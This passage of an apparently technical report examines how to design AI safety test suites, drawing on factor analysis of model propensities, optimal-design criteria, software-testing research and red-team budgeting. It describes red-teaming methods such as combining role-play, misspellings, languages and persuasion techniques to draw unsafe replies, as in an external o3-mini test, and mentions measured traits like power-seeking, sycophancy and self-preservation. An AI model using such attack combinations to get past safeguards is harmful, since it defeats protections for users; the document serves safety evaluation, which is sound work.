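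Leaving out a dimension can also create an apparent difference between companies. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic language models with the same overall refusal score, 13 probes seemed to favour one company. When they matched the models separately on each type of request, only one probe did.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. It reports an "eigenvalue dominance ratio" of 7.37 and concludes that refusal is one-dimensional, though with some gaps expected in specific kinds of harm. The two results may be compatible. Direct requests and requests inside scenarios had a correlation of 0.79 on HarmBench, so both datasets could have one strong dimension and some weak ones. The weak dimensions hardly affect predictions of an average score, but worst-direction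 coverage depends on how well a suite measures them.

### Correlations that depend on the sample

The evidence is thinnest for AI agents, which act through tools and can do more damage than chatbots. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 language models. Across 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions had almost no correlation with avoiding harmful tasks (+0.02), although results from the first seven models had suggested a trade-off between the two (−0.64).

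A quarter of random groups of seven language models from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated. Even starting from all 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were removed.

Parallel analysis of three safety scores and two knowledge tests kept no dimensions. The largest eigenvalue, about 2.0, fell narrowly short of the threshold of about 2.2 set by random tables. Although 18 language models are too few to rule out a shared dimension, Wang and colleagues sensibly decline to infer one. The strongest relation they found was between avoiding harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge, but both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

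Larger samples do not remove the problem if they contain a different mix of language models. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a reasoning test among 188 well-known language models. Among all 4,576 on the same leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5, largely because the full set had a different mix of sizes and bigger language models tend to do better on both tests. An evaluator using only the smaller sample would see a trade-off between the two abilities, even though scores on the two tests tend to rise together in the full set.

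Sha and Zhao also measured how many independent signals a benchmark provides, using a formula called effective dimensionality:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the variation among language models. Two equal eigenvalues give an ED of 2, while eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give 1.2, because the second dimension accounts for only a tenth of the variation. The leaderboard's six benchmarks had an ED of 1.7.

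BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had an ED of 29 across 153 language models, but parallel analysis found that only eight or nine dimensions exceeded what random data would produce. When Sha and Zhao split the language models into random halves and looked for the same dimensions in both, the first matched well (0.86), the second moderately (0.69), and the rest poorly (below 0.5). So parallel analysis can accept a dimension that another sample of language models would not reproduce. These tasks test capability, but safety researchers usually have no more than 153 language models to work with, and often far fewer.

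### Dimensions that survive further training

A better test of stability is to alter language models deliberately and see which traits change together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 traits, including sycophancy and power-seeking, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They strengthened one trait at a time in three language models, using prompts, examples or further training, and measured the effects on all the others.

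A factor analysis of 19 traits in three language models gave three dimensions. The first links narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy, the second contrasts caring with punitiveness, and the third links honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Each dimension matched closely across the models, scoring at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random data rarely exceeds 0.58. This is the best evidence that some dimensions of behaviour are stable, although two of the three models are versions of the same model.

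Hunter and colleagues found different dimensions from those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, partly because Hunter's factor analysis left out refusal. Self-preservation fitted none of Hunter's dimensions, and its largest loading was −0.07. Petrova and Burden also found that it didn't fit their dimensions, using different tests and language models, so it should have its own probes.

The side effects also depended on the kind of training. Across different language models trained with the same method, the side effects had a correlation of 0.71 for fine-tuning on examples and 0.63 for reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two methods was only 0.42. A developer who changes the training method may therefore change which traits go together, and an evaluator's prior based on older language models would then be wrong. One side effect of fine-tuning for cooperation was that all three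 language models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue is the least reliable

Factor analysis normally calculates a dimension's eigenvalue by summing the squared loadings on it. The information matrix also sums squared loadings, so a dimension that explains little of the variation among language models will usually be badly measured, and it will also be the one researchers know least about.

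A loading estimated from N language models has a random error of up to about 1/√N, or 0.09 for 134 models and 0.24 for 18. The error is no smaller for weak loadings than for strong ones. With an error of 0.1, a true loading of 0.7 could be estimated as 0.6 to 0.8, which gives a square of 0.36 to 0.64, and a true loading of 0.2 could be estimated as 0.1 to 0.3, which gives a square of 0.01 to 0.09. The estimated information scales with the squared loading, so it would vary by a factor of less than two for the strong dimension and by a factor of nine for the weak one.

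Errors on many probes partly cancel out unless they share a cause, such as the inclusion of several language models from one developer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, reports five dimensions in how 25 language models described themselves. Most of the dimensions remained when the researchers removed any one developer's models, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity dimension's match with the original fell to 0.61, well below the 0.85 that psychologists usually require.

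The next table shows how an evaluator would divide 100 probes between a strong dimension with a loading of 0.7 and a weak dimension, for different estimates of the weak dimension's loading.

| Estimated loading on the weak dimension | D split (strong / weak) | A split | E split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 / 50 | 13 / 87 | 2 / 98 |
| 0.2 | 50 / 50 | 22 / 78 | 8 / 92 |
| 0.3 | 50 / 50 | 30 / 70 | 16 / 84 |

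If the true loading is 0.3 but the estimate is 0.1, an evaluator using E-optimality runs two probes on the strong dimension instead of 16, which makes the variance on that dimension eight times as large. The D-optimal split does not change, although overestimated probes within each dimension can still distort a D-optimal design.

Including a dimension that does not exist wastes even more of the testing budget. Suppose a statistical model has two real dimensions with loadings of 0.7 and a third, with loadings of 0.2, that is only a side effect of text matching. A D-optimal suite would use 33% of its budget on the third dimension, an A-optimal suite 64% and an E-optimal suite 86%. A V-optimal suite would use much of its budget there only if the target tests depended on that dimension. If the third dimension were real and dangerous, however, the E-optimal suite would be the most likely to expose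 it.

Leaving out a weak dimension does little harm if the evaluator wants a good average, since three components were enough to reproduce BigCodeBench's ranking of language models almost perfectly. It matters more for worst-direction coverage, because the omitted dimension may be the worst direction, and no design criterion can cover a dimension that is missing from the model.

A reasonable precaution is to refit the statistical model several times, leaving out one developer each time, to check whether the worst-measured direction stays the same. If it does, E-optimality can improve the measurement of a real dimension. If it changes, the evaluator can apply the criterion only to the dimensions that persist, and set aside a fixed number of probes for behaviours like self-preservation that fit none of them.

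## Evidence from software testing on which faults are missed

Software testers can plant a fault in a program, run a test suite and see whether the suite finds it, which safety evaluators seldom do. Testers have argued for decades about whether to draw inputs at random or to divide all possible inputs into groups and test every group. This choice is similar to the one between average information and worst-direction coverage, although testers have no latent dimensions or information matrix. The grouped approach, called partition testing, is the closest thing in software to a safety suite that leaves nothing uncovered. It looks obviously better, since random tests may never touch some feature of the program.

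### Random tests against partition tests

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books of the late 1970s. One dismissed random testing as "probably the poorest" method, while the other recommended it for a program's final tests. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, tried to settle the matter by simulation. They divided the inputs of imaginary programs into 25 or 50 groups. For each group, there was a 2% chance that the program failed on nearly every input; otherwise, it failed on fewer than 5% of them. With one test per group, partition testing found a failure only slightly more often than the same number of random tests. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so if working out the groups took much time, it would have been better to run seven more random tests.

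Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found the earlier simulation's result so counterintuitive that they reran it with many other settings. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Whether the inputs in a group tended to pass or fail together made little difference, although that was supposed to be the reason for grouping them. Partition testing could do clearly better when the simulation included small "hidden" groups that random tests rarely reached, but only if enough of those groups were full of failures. With a low overall failure rate, it did better if at least 1% of the hidden groups failed on every input, and did worse if only 0.1% did.

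A small example shows why. Suppose a tester can run 100 tests on a program that fails on 0.5% of its inputs. A large group holds 90% of the inputs and a small group holds the other 10%. If the groups have failure rates θ₁ and θ₂ and get n₁ and n₂ tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂

If all the failures are in one group, that group's failure rate is 5% for the small group but only 0.56% for the large one.

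| Tests (large / small group) | All failures in the small group | All failures in the large group | Same failure rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 10 / 90 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The equal split is far better than random testing if the failures are in the small group and much worse if they are in the large one. A tester who knows only that one group holds all the failures should prefer the equal split if there is at least a 22% chance that it is the small group. Almost all of the gain comes from knowing, or guessing correctly, where the failures cluster, rather than from the grouping itself.

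Hamlet and Taylor drew the same conclusion from their simulations and proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to the parts of a program most likely to be faulty. Their examples include code written by the least experienced programmer, code changed late in the project, and code that makes a designer uneasy. A safety team has similar clues, such as a new training method or a tester's vague worry about the model's tone.

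### The cautious allocation

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with a formal analysis and showed that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests. T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu extended this to groups of any size, as long as each gets tests in proportion to its size, like the 90/10 split in the table. Chen and Yu later proved that every other allocation is worse than random testing for at least one program.

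The guarantee is weak because a method that is never worse than random testing may be hardly better. Chen, Tse and Yu describe an experiment with planted faults in which testers divided the inputs into as many equal groups as they had tests and ran one test in each group. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

Chen and Yu also looked for the allocation with the best worst case. Their method starts with one test in each group, then repeatedly adds a test to the group with the smallest share of its inputs tested. The result is proportional allocation, or as near to it as whole numbers allow. An equal split between groups is not necessarily the cautious choice, because it does badly in the worst case for a given number of failing inputs, which is that they are thinly spread through the largest group. E-optimality guards against a different worst case, a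 direction with little information, so it can move most of the budget to a trait that few conversations depend on.

Proportional allocation also requires knowing how big each group is. For a chatbot, the natural measure is a topic's share of real conversations, but a suite of 1,000 probes allocated this way would probably include none on a topic that comes up once in 100,000 conversations, even one as dangerous as nerve agents. The allocation therefore has to account for severity, as it does when a team divides a red-team budget between kinds of harm. Although sceptical of partition testing, Hamlet and Taylor say it is the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures.

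*Partition testing vs. random testing* (Gutjahr, 1999) treats the failure rates as uncertain and gives a result more favourable to equal coverage. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value in every group, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and can be up to k times as likely, where k is the number of groups. Suppose that each group in the example independently has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and that a fault makes 5% of the group's inputs fail. The equal split then finds a failure with probability 0.18, and random testing with probability 0.13. Fifty tests are enough to find most faults of that size in the large group, so the other 50 are more useful in the small one.

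The disagreement is therefore about what the tester should expect before testing. If unusual inputs are at least as likely to fail as ordinary ones, small groups should get a larger share of the tests than their size alone would give them. This condition seems plausible for language models, because developers train them mostly to behave well in ordinary situations and attackers look for unusual ones.

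### More failures found, more failures left

Most of these studies count a method as successful if it finds at least one failure. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) instead evaluates a method by how often the program would still fail after its developers had fixed everything the tests found. This is much closer to counting missed failures.

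In one of their examples, a program has a big fault that affects 1% of inputs in ordinary use and five small faults that affect 0.1% each. One tester runs six tests drawn from ordinary use. Another runs six targeted tests, each aimed at a different fault, with a 50% chance of hitting each small fault and a 1% chance of hitting the big one. The targeted tests find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for the tests from ordinary use. But the targeted tests usually miss the big fault, so the program's failure rate falls to 1% or lower only 4% of the time after them, compared with 6% after the tests from ordinary use.

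The better method can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, with 20 faults, targeted testing left a lower expected failure rate than testing from ordinary use after 400 tests (0.23% against 0.25%). After 10,000 tests, targeted testing left the higher rate (0.19% against 0.07%), because its tests had almost no chance of hitting 19 of the faults.

Frankl and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate their argument, and they measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure. A fault that rarely causes a failure but could kill someone might matter more than one that causes failures often. Still, the examples show why it is a mistake to compare two safety suites by the number of unsafe replies they elicit, because a suite can produce a hundred variations on one jailbreak and miss the most common failure.

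### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Programmers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. A suite can't find a fault in code it never runs. It is less clear whether high coverage means that a suite is good at finding faults, because suites with high coverage also tend to have more tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of a test suite's coverage from the effect of its size. They made 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. The suites ranged from 3 to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites of each size for each program that had enough tests. A tool then planted about 148,000 faults across the five programs, one at a time, by making small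 changes such as reversing a condition or deleting a method call.

Without adjusting for suite size, coverage correlated strongly with the share of planted faults found, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 in every program. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, usually low or moderate. It varied a lot between programs, remaining between 0.46 and 0.85 in Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, but dropping to essentially zero in Joda Time, a library for dates and times. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one similar to what US aviation regulators require for the most critical software, did no better than counting the lines that the tests ran.

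A second measure was the share of faults found among those in code that the suite had run. Its correlations with coverage were generally low among suites of the same size. But this measure leaves out the main benefit of coverage, which is reaching code that would otherwise go untested. The share of all planted faults found is the better measure for studying missed faults, and coverage kept some of its value on that measure.

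A larger limitation for this report is that Inozemtseva and Holmes excluded every planted change that a program's entire test suite failed to detect, assuming it was harmless. In Apache POI, they excluded 35% of the planted changes. Many probably were harmless, but this method also removes every real fault that all the existing tests missed, which are the faults a safety evaluator would most like to know about.

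### Later objections

Other researchers got conflicting results. Gopinath and colleagues, also in 2014, compared the test suites of 250 Java projects and found that coverage strongly predicted the detection of planted faults, and that suite size added nothing to the prediction. Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults and found that suites that caught more planted faults were also better at catching real ones. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) used 231 of those real faults and found that this relationship almost disappeared when they compared suites of the same size.

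Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that much of the conflict comes from the statistics. When a suite either finds a fault or doesn't, the correlation with a continuous score cannot reach 1, even if the score is a perfect guide. Its maximum is about 0.8 if half of the suites find the fault, and 0.58 if 10% or 90% do. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect a real fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests would find it 91% of the time, so the highest possible correlation was 0.56. Researchers who apply the usual rules of thumb to such numbers may therefore mistake a strong relationship for a weak one.

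This is a serious problem for the 2018 study but not for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of thousands of faults each suite found. A different objection applies to their study, because coverage and size are so closely related in randomly drawn suites that holding one fixed leaves little variation in the other. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues think it is pointless to ask which of the two "explains" fault detection, and add that no developer aims for a particular number of tests.

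A safety evaluator's budget fixes the number of probes, so comparing suites of equal size makes more sense for evaluators than for programmers. But randomly drawn suites can't show what would happen if the same budget were spent deliberately on coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes's advice to treat low coverage as a warning, but not high coverage as a target, holds in either case. A harm category with no probes is a problem, but having probes in every category is very little evidence of how many failures the suite would find.

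### Covering combinations of settings

Some faults appear only when particular values of two or more settings occur together. Testers look for these faults with covering arrays. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman define a covering array as a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t of the settings. With t = 2, the array covers every pair of values from any two settings.

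Suppose a prompt may or may not use role-play, misspellings and a foreign language. There are eight possible combinations, but four prompts cover every pair of values:

- none of the three
- role-play with misspellings
- role-play in a foreign language
- misspellings in a foreign language

These prompts will reveal the failure if role-play in a foreign language always breaks the model's refusals, but will miss it if it needs all three features at once. The number of tests saved grows quickly as features are added, because for a fixed t the number needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of features. Even with twenty features at three levels each, a small array can cover all the pairs.

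The method depends on most failures needing only a few settings, and on people having listed the right ones. Lanus and Freeman point out that listing them is harder for AI, because its requirements are often implicit in the training data and nobody may know in advance which conditions matter. They do cite encouraging results from image recognition, where a model trained on pictures of aeroplanes in Southern California did worse on Northern California, but a model trained on the north did not do worse on the south. The northern pictures covered more of the pairs of conditions found in the southern pictures than the reverse. But the researchers were measuring gaps in the training data, which outside evaluators of a language model can seldom access.

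### The external test of o3-mini

In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues tried a method of this kind on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). Each prompt combined one of 6 writing styles (such as slang or role-play), one of 5 persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert) and one of 14 categories of harm, giving 420 combinations. Their tool, ASTRAL, used language models to write 24 prompts for each combination, or 10,080 in all, and GPT-3.5 to grade the replies. The researchers then checked by hand the 151 replies that GPT-3.5 had graded as unsafe or uncertain, and confirmed 87 as unsafe.

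| Category (720 prompts each) | Confirmed unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Controversial topics and politics | 33 |
| Animal abuse | 14 |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 13 |
| Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 8 |
| Sexual content | 5 |
| Eight other categories | 14 in total |
| Self-harm | 0 |

Covering every pair of settings, instead of every combination of three, would have taken only 84 prompts. There are 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of category and style, so at least 84 prompts are needed, and 84 are enough if the tester rotates through the persuasion techniques. If each prompt had failed at the average rate for its category, those 84 prompts would have had only a 52% chance of producing at least one unsafe reply, about the same as 84 prompts drawn at random from the grid.

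Covering arrays work best when a bad combination fails every time, but language models often fail only on some attempts. Even the 24 prompts that ASTRAL generated per combination would have a 29% chance of missing a failure that occurs on 5% of attempts. An evaluator limited to 420 prompts must therefore choose between trying every combination once and trying a fifth of them five times each. Arrieta and colleagues report their counts by category but not by style or persuasion technique, so their results don't show whether particular pairings caused failures, which the evaluator would need to know to choose well.

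The largest group of failures seems to have come from recent news, which was not a dimension of the grid. ASTRAL searches recent news for material, and Arrieta and colleagues ran one set of prompts from November 2024 and another from January 2025. With the same version of the tool, 2 of 90 prompts on controversial topics produced unsafe replies in the November set and 29 of 450 in the January set. They suggest the difference arose because many of the January prompts mentioned Donald Trump's pardons of the January 6th offenders. The numbers are small, and people disagree about which political answers are unsafe. Still, both sets covered every combination of style, persuasion and category, so a tester who looked only at that coverage would have had no reason to write the second set.

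The test could have missed failures in other ways too. OpenAI's system blocked about 45% of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, so the results describe the model and its filter together. Nobody checked the 9,929 replies that GPT-3.5 had graded as safe. If it was wrong about 1% of them, the test elicited twice as many unsafe replies as were reported.

### Estimating what the tests have not found

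Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Because each test is so cheap, crude methods can beat clever ones. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* gives a limit on how slow a clever method may be. Its ideal systematic tester never tests the same group twice, and every group consists entirely of passing inputs or entirely of failing ones. If the goal is to have tested groups that together hold a share x of all inputs, random testing is more efficient whenever the systematic tester takes more than

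1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

times as long per test, where e is about 2.718. For a goal of 90%, that is about 4 times as long. For 99%, it is about 37 times, because random tests waste more and more effort on groups they have already hit. Handwritten probes could easily cost more than four times as much as prompts drawn from real conversations. But if a person has to grade every reply, grading may dominate the cost of both, and then careful selection is affordable.

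Fuzzing researchers also estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new. They use a formula that I. J. Good published, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and sorts the unsafe replies into 30 kinds, eight of which appear only once. Only the eight conversations with those replies showed a kind of failure that was absent from the other 9,999, so the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is about 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. In a service with a million conversations a day, about 800 of them would contain a kind of failure that the audit had missed.

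This method directly estimates the frequency of missed failures, which no optimality criterion does. It doesn't need latent dimensions, and it can show that a suite is inadequate even when nobody knows what the missing failures are. An evaluator could also use it to decide when to stop reading conversations and spend the money on something else.

The estimate has limits that matter for safety. The auditor has to recognise failures on reading them, and the result depends on how finely the auditor sorts them. With only the 14 categories of the o3-mini test, a completely new kind of political failure would not count as new. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same source as future use. A red team that builds each attack on the last one breaks that assumption, so the auditor cannot use its findings in the formula without adjustment. Because the estimate measures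 how often failures occur rather than how harmful they are, a catastrophic but very rare failure adds almost nothing to it.

### Planting failures in language models

Software testers usually assume that fixing a fault makes a program safer, and Frankl and colleagues build this into their model. This assumption is riskier for language models, because training that changes one trait can change others, as Hunter and colleagues found. After a fix, an evaluator therefore needs to rerun tests that the old version passed, including tests of behaviour that seems unrelated.

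Planting faults is the software-testing practice most worth borrowing. Researchers can already train a particular bad trait into a language model, as Hunter and colleagues did. They could produce a few dozen models with different planted failures, test each model with D-, A- and E-optimal suites of the same size and a random suite for comparison, and count how many failures each suite missed. This would test the criteria on missed failures, which are the outcome that matters, rather than on the accuracy of a score.

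The result would depend on which failures the researchers chose to plant. If they planted only traits that the statistical model already represented, the optimal suites would have an unfair advantage over the random one. A better experiment would have one team choose the failures and another choose the probes, without either knowing the other's choices. Even then, the experiment would test only failures that somebody had thought of.

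## How to divide a red-team budget

Suppose a red team can make 1,000 attempts to get unsafe replies from a language model, and sorts the model's uses into two areas. The common area accounts for 90% of use, and the team expects 10% of attempts there to produce a failure. The severe area accounts for the other 10% of use, and the team expects 0.1% of attempts there to produce a failure, but a failure there could lead to deaths.

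The team might want to estimate the overall failure rate, bound the failure rate in each area, or find unknown failures. Each aim requires a very different division of the 1,000 attempts.

### Estimating the overall rate

The overall rate is the average of the two areas' rates weighted by use, which the team expects to be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 9%. If the team draws n₁ prompts at random from the common area and n₂ from the severe area, and the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the variance of its estimate is

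0.9² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + 0.1² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Moving one attempt from the severe area to the common area lowers the common area's part of this by about 0.9² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁² and raises the severe area's part by about 0.1² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂². At the best split these amounts are equal, so the number of attempts in each area should be proportional to

share of use × √(p(1 − p))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The formula gives the common area a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the severe area a weight of 0.1 × 0.0316 = 0.00316, so the severe area gets 1.2% of the budget, or 12 attempts.

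All 12 attempts in the severe area will probably produce safe replies, but this is very weak evidence that failures there are rare. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)¹². At 95% confidence, the team can rule out only rates that make this chance less than 5%, which are those above 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. After 500 attempts with no failures, this limit falls to 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or 0.6%.

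| Allocation (common / severe) | Standard error of the overall rate | Upper bound for the severe area after no failures | Chance of seeing a failure there if its rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, 988/12 | 0.86 points | 22% | 1% |
| In proportion to use, 900/100 | 0.90 points | 3.0% | 10% |
| Equal, 500/500 | 1.21 points | 0.6% | 39% |

Proportional allocation, the cautious choice in partition testing, reduces the bound from 22% to 3% and is only 0.04 points less precise than Neyman allocation. A safety team therefore seems to have little reason to choose Neyman allocation.

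Neyman allocation also depends on a guess about the failure rates. If the severe area fails 5% of the time, 12 attempts have a 54% chance of showing no failures. If the team then replaces its guess for p with the observed rate of zero, p(1 − p) is also zero, and the formula gives the severe area no further attempts.

If the team estimates expected harm instead of the number of failures, each area's share is also multiplied by the harm of one failure there. The split becomes equal when a failure in the severe area does about 85 times as much harm as one in the common area.

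### Bounding the rate in every area

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below r, a team needs about 3/r random attempts with no failures. Even if it made all 1,000 attempts in the severe area and saw no failures, it could show only that the rate is below 0.3%, three times the rate it expects. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme example. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a company that relies on random testing must drive at least 100 million miles before it can be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying.

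An equal split gives equal bounds only if neither area produces any failures. In the common area, 500 attempts would produce about 50 failures, and the upper bound would be about 12.5%. More attempts there would bring the bound closer to 10% but not below it. The team already knows that the common area has a problem, so it would do better to fix the failures and test again.

A team might also want to account for severity by setting the same limit on expected harm in each area, based on how often people use it and how bad a failure would be. If testing finds no failures in either area, the attempts should be divided in proportion to use times harm. An equal split is right if a failure in the severe area does nine times as much harm as one in the common area. If it does 1,000 times as much, the severe area gets 991 of the 1,000 attempts and the common area gets nine, but the severe area's bound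 only falls to 0.3%, from 0.6% under an equal split.

A limit on the failure rate is different from a limit on the standard error. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how many times to ask a language model to score each reply when its scores vary between requests. The paper's method does not require the variances in advance. Its largest error is nearly optimal, and it clearly outperforms giving every reply the same number of scores. If the variances are known, the ideal number of scores for each reply is proportional to the variance of its scores.

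Equalising the standard errors would serve the red team badly. The variance p(1 − p) is tiny when failures are rare, so the severe area would get only 11 attempts. This rule is E-optimality with failure rates as the parameters. With log-odds as the parameters, E-optimality gives the severe area 989 attempts. D-optimality gives a 500/500 split in both cases. Worst-direction coverage therefore protects an area with rare, severe failures only if the evaluator chooses suitable parameters. D-optimality happens to give a reasonable split here, even though severity is not part of the criterion.

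### Searching where failures are likely

A red team that only wanted to see failures would make all 1,000 attempts in the common area, where it could expect about 100 failures. Uesato and colleagues state the extreme version, that a tester who knows the failure probability of every starting condition can find a failure fastest by repeatedly testing the one most likely to fail.

To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester should instead draw each condition with a probability proportional to its frequency in use times the square root of its failure probability. For rare failures, this is nearly the same as Neyman's rule. If one condition is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as another that is equally common in use, it gets ten times as many tests, and the tester gives each of its results less weight to compensate. The estimate is unbiased only if every condition that could cause a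 failure has some chance of being selected.

Real testers do not know these probabilities. Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict them, using data from earlier versions of the same AI agent, which had failed more often. They drew many starting conditions at random and tested the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, random testing needed about 110,000 runs to find one fall, and the guided search needed 33. For a simulated car, the figures were 1,000 and 5. These are medians over five agents.

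Retesting the conditions that had made the humanoid fall during training took about 10,000 runs, so predicting where failures were likely was far more useful than listing old ones. The researchers acknowledge that the method still depends on the new agent failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed.

### One surrogate with two selection rules

Google DeepMind's *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies both aims to generative AI using a single surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the results of tests nobody has run yet. The surrogate gives a predicted failure score μ(x) and a variance k(x, x) for each prompt x, and a covariance k(x, z) for every pair of prompts, which is high if models tend to fail on both or pass both. It is a Gaussian process, and the researchers normally fit it to other models' results on the same benchmark. After each new result, the surrogate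 updates its predictions for related prompts.

To estimate the average failure rate, ProEval picks the prompt with the highest value of

(average of k(x, z) over all prompts z)² / (k(x, x) + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a result. This is the amount by which testing x reduces the variance of the estimated average. In the language of optimal design it is c-optimality, with the benchmark average as the one combination that matters. The value does not depend on the results so far, so an evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance.

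To find failures, ProEval instead picks the prompt with the largest variance k(x, x) among those that satisfy

μ(x) + β√k(x, x) ≥ λ

Here λ is the score that counts as a failure, and β sets how readily the search includes prompts with a low but uncertain prediction. Take λ = 0.5, β = 0 and three prompts:

- predicted score 0.9, variance 0.02
- predicted score 0.6, variance 0.20
- predicted score 0.05, variance 0.04

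ProEval would test the prompt with a score of 0.6, because it will probably produce a failure and the surrogate's prediction for it is the most uncertain. The prompt with a score of 0.05 is not eligible, although the rule for estimating the average might choose it if its result were informative about many other prompts. With β = 3, its upper value would be 0.05 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.65, making it eligible. For the red team with 1,000 attempts, a low β would probably exclude the whole severe area, where the predicted failure rate is 0.1%. The score could measure severity, but in the experiments it was 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

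### How well ProEval estimates failure rates

ProEval estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on four benchmarks to within one percentage point, using 8 to 65 times fewer prompts than the competing methods and often only one or two. One or two results provide very little information about a new model, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from the results of earlier models.

The next table gives the average error in percentage points on the four safety datasets, when the evaluator tests only 1% of the prompts.

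| Dataset | Pass rate on random prompts | ProEval's surrogate, random prompts | ProEval's surrogate, chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| DIVE (images) | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The surrogate helped on every dataset. Choosing the prompts helped on DIVE and Jigsaw but made almost no difference on the other two. However, all four datasets test language models as judges, where the model rates whether content is safe and fails when it disagrees with human raters. The results therefore don't show how well ProEval would estimate a model's own rate of unsafe replies.

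A new benchmark has no earlier results, so the surrogate has to rely on similarities between the prompts' texts. In that case, ProEval still beat random sampling on six of nine datasets, but on DICES its error was 26 points, compared with 10 for random sampling.

Unsuitable past models can increase the error even more. When Huang and colleagues fitted the surrogate without filtering out models that behaved differently from the one under test, the error rose by up to 100 times. Closely related models, such as Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted each other to within one point. The smaller Gemma-3-12B predicted the others with errors above ten points.

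ProEval handles this by grouping models by their results on other benchmarks and using only those in the same group as the new one. If the group contains fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. This precaution is sensible, but a safety team would have to fall back on random sampling for a model that differs from all its predecessors, which is the kind it most needs to test.

### The failures that ProEval found

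The failure search again tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time on yes-or-no reasoning questions in the style of the StrategyQA benchmark and school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. Each run used 100 questions. Some methods selected existing questions, and others had Gemini 3 Pro write new ones. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions spread over topics with how much their embeddings differ. As calculated, it cannot exceed 0.75.

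| Method | StrategyQA: failure rate | Diversity | GSM8K: failure rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions at random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Existing questions chosen by the surrogate | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions based on random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
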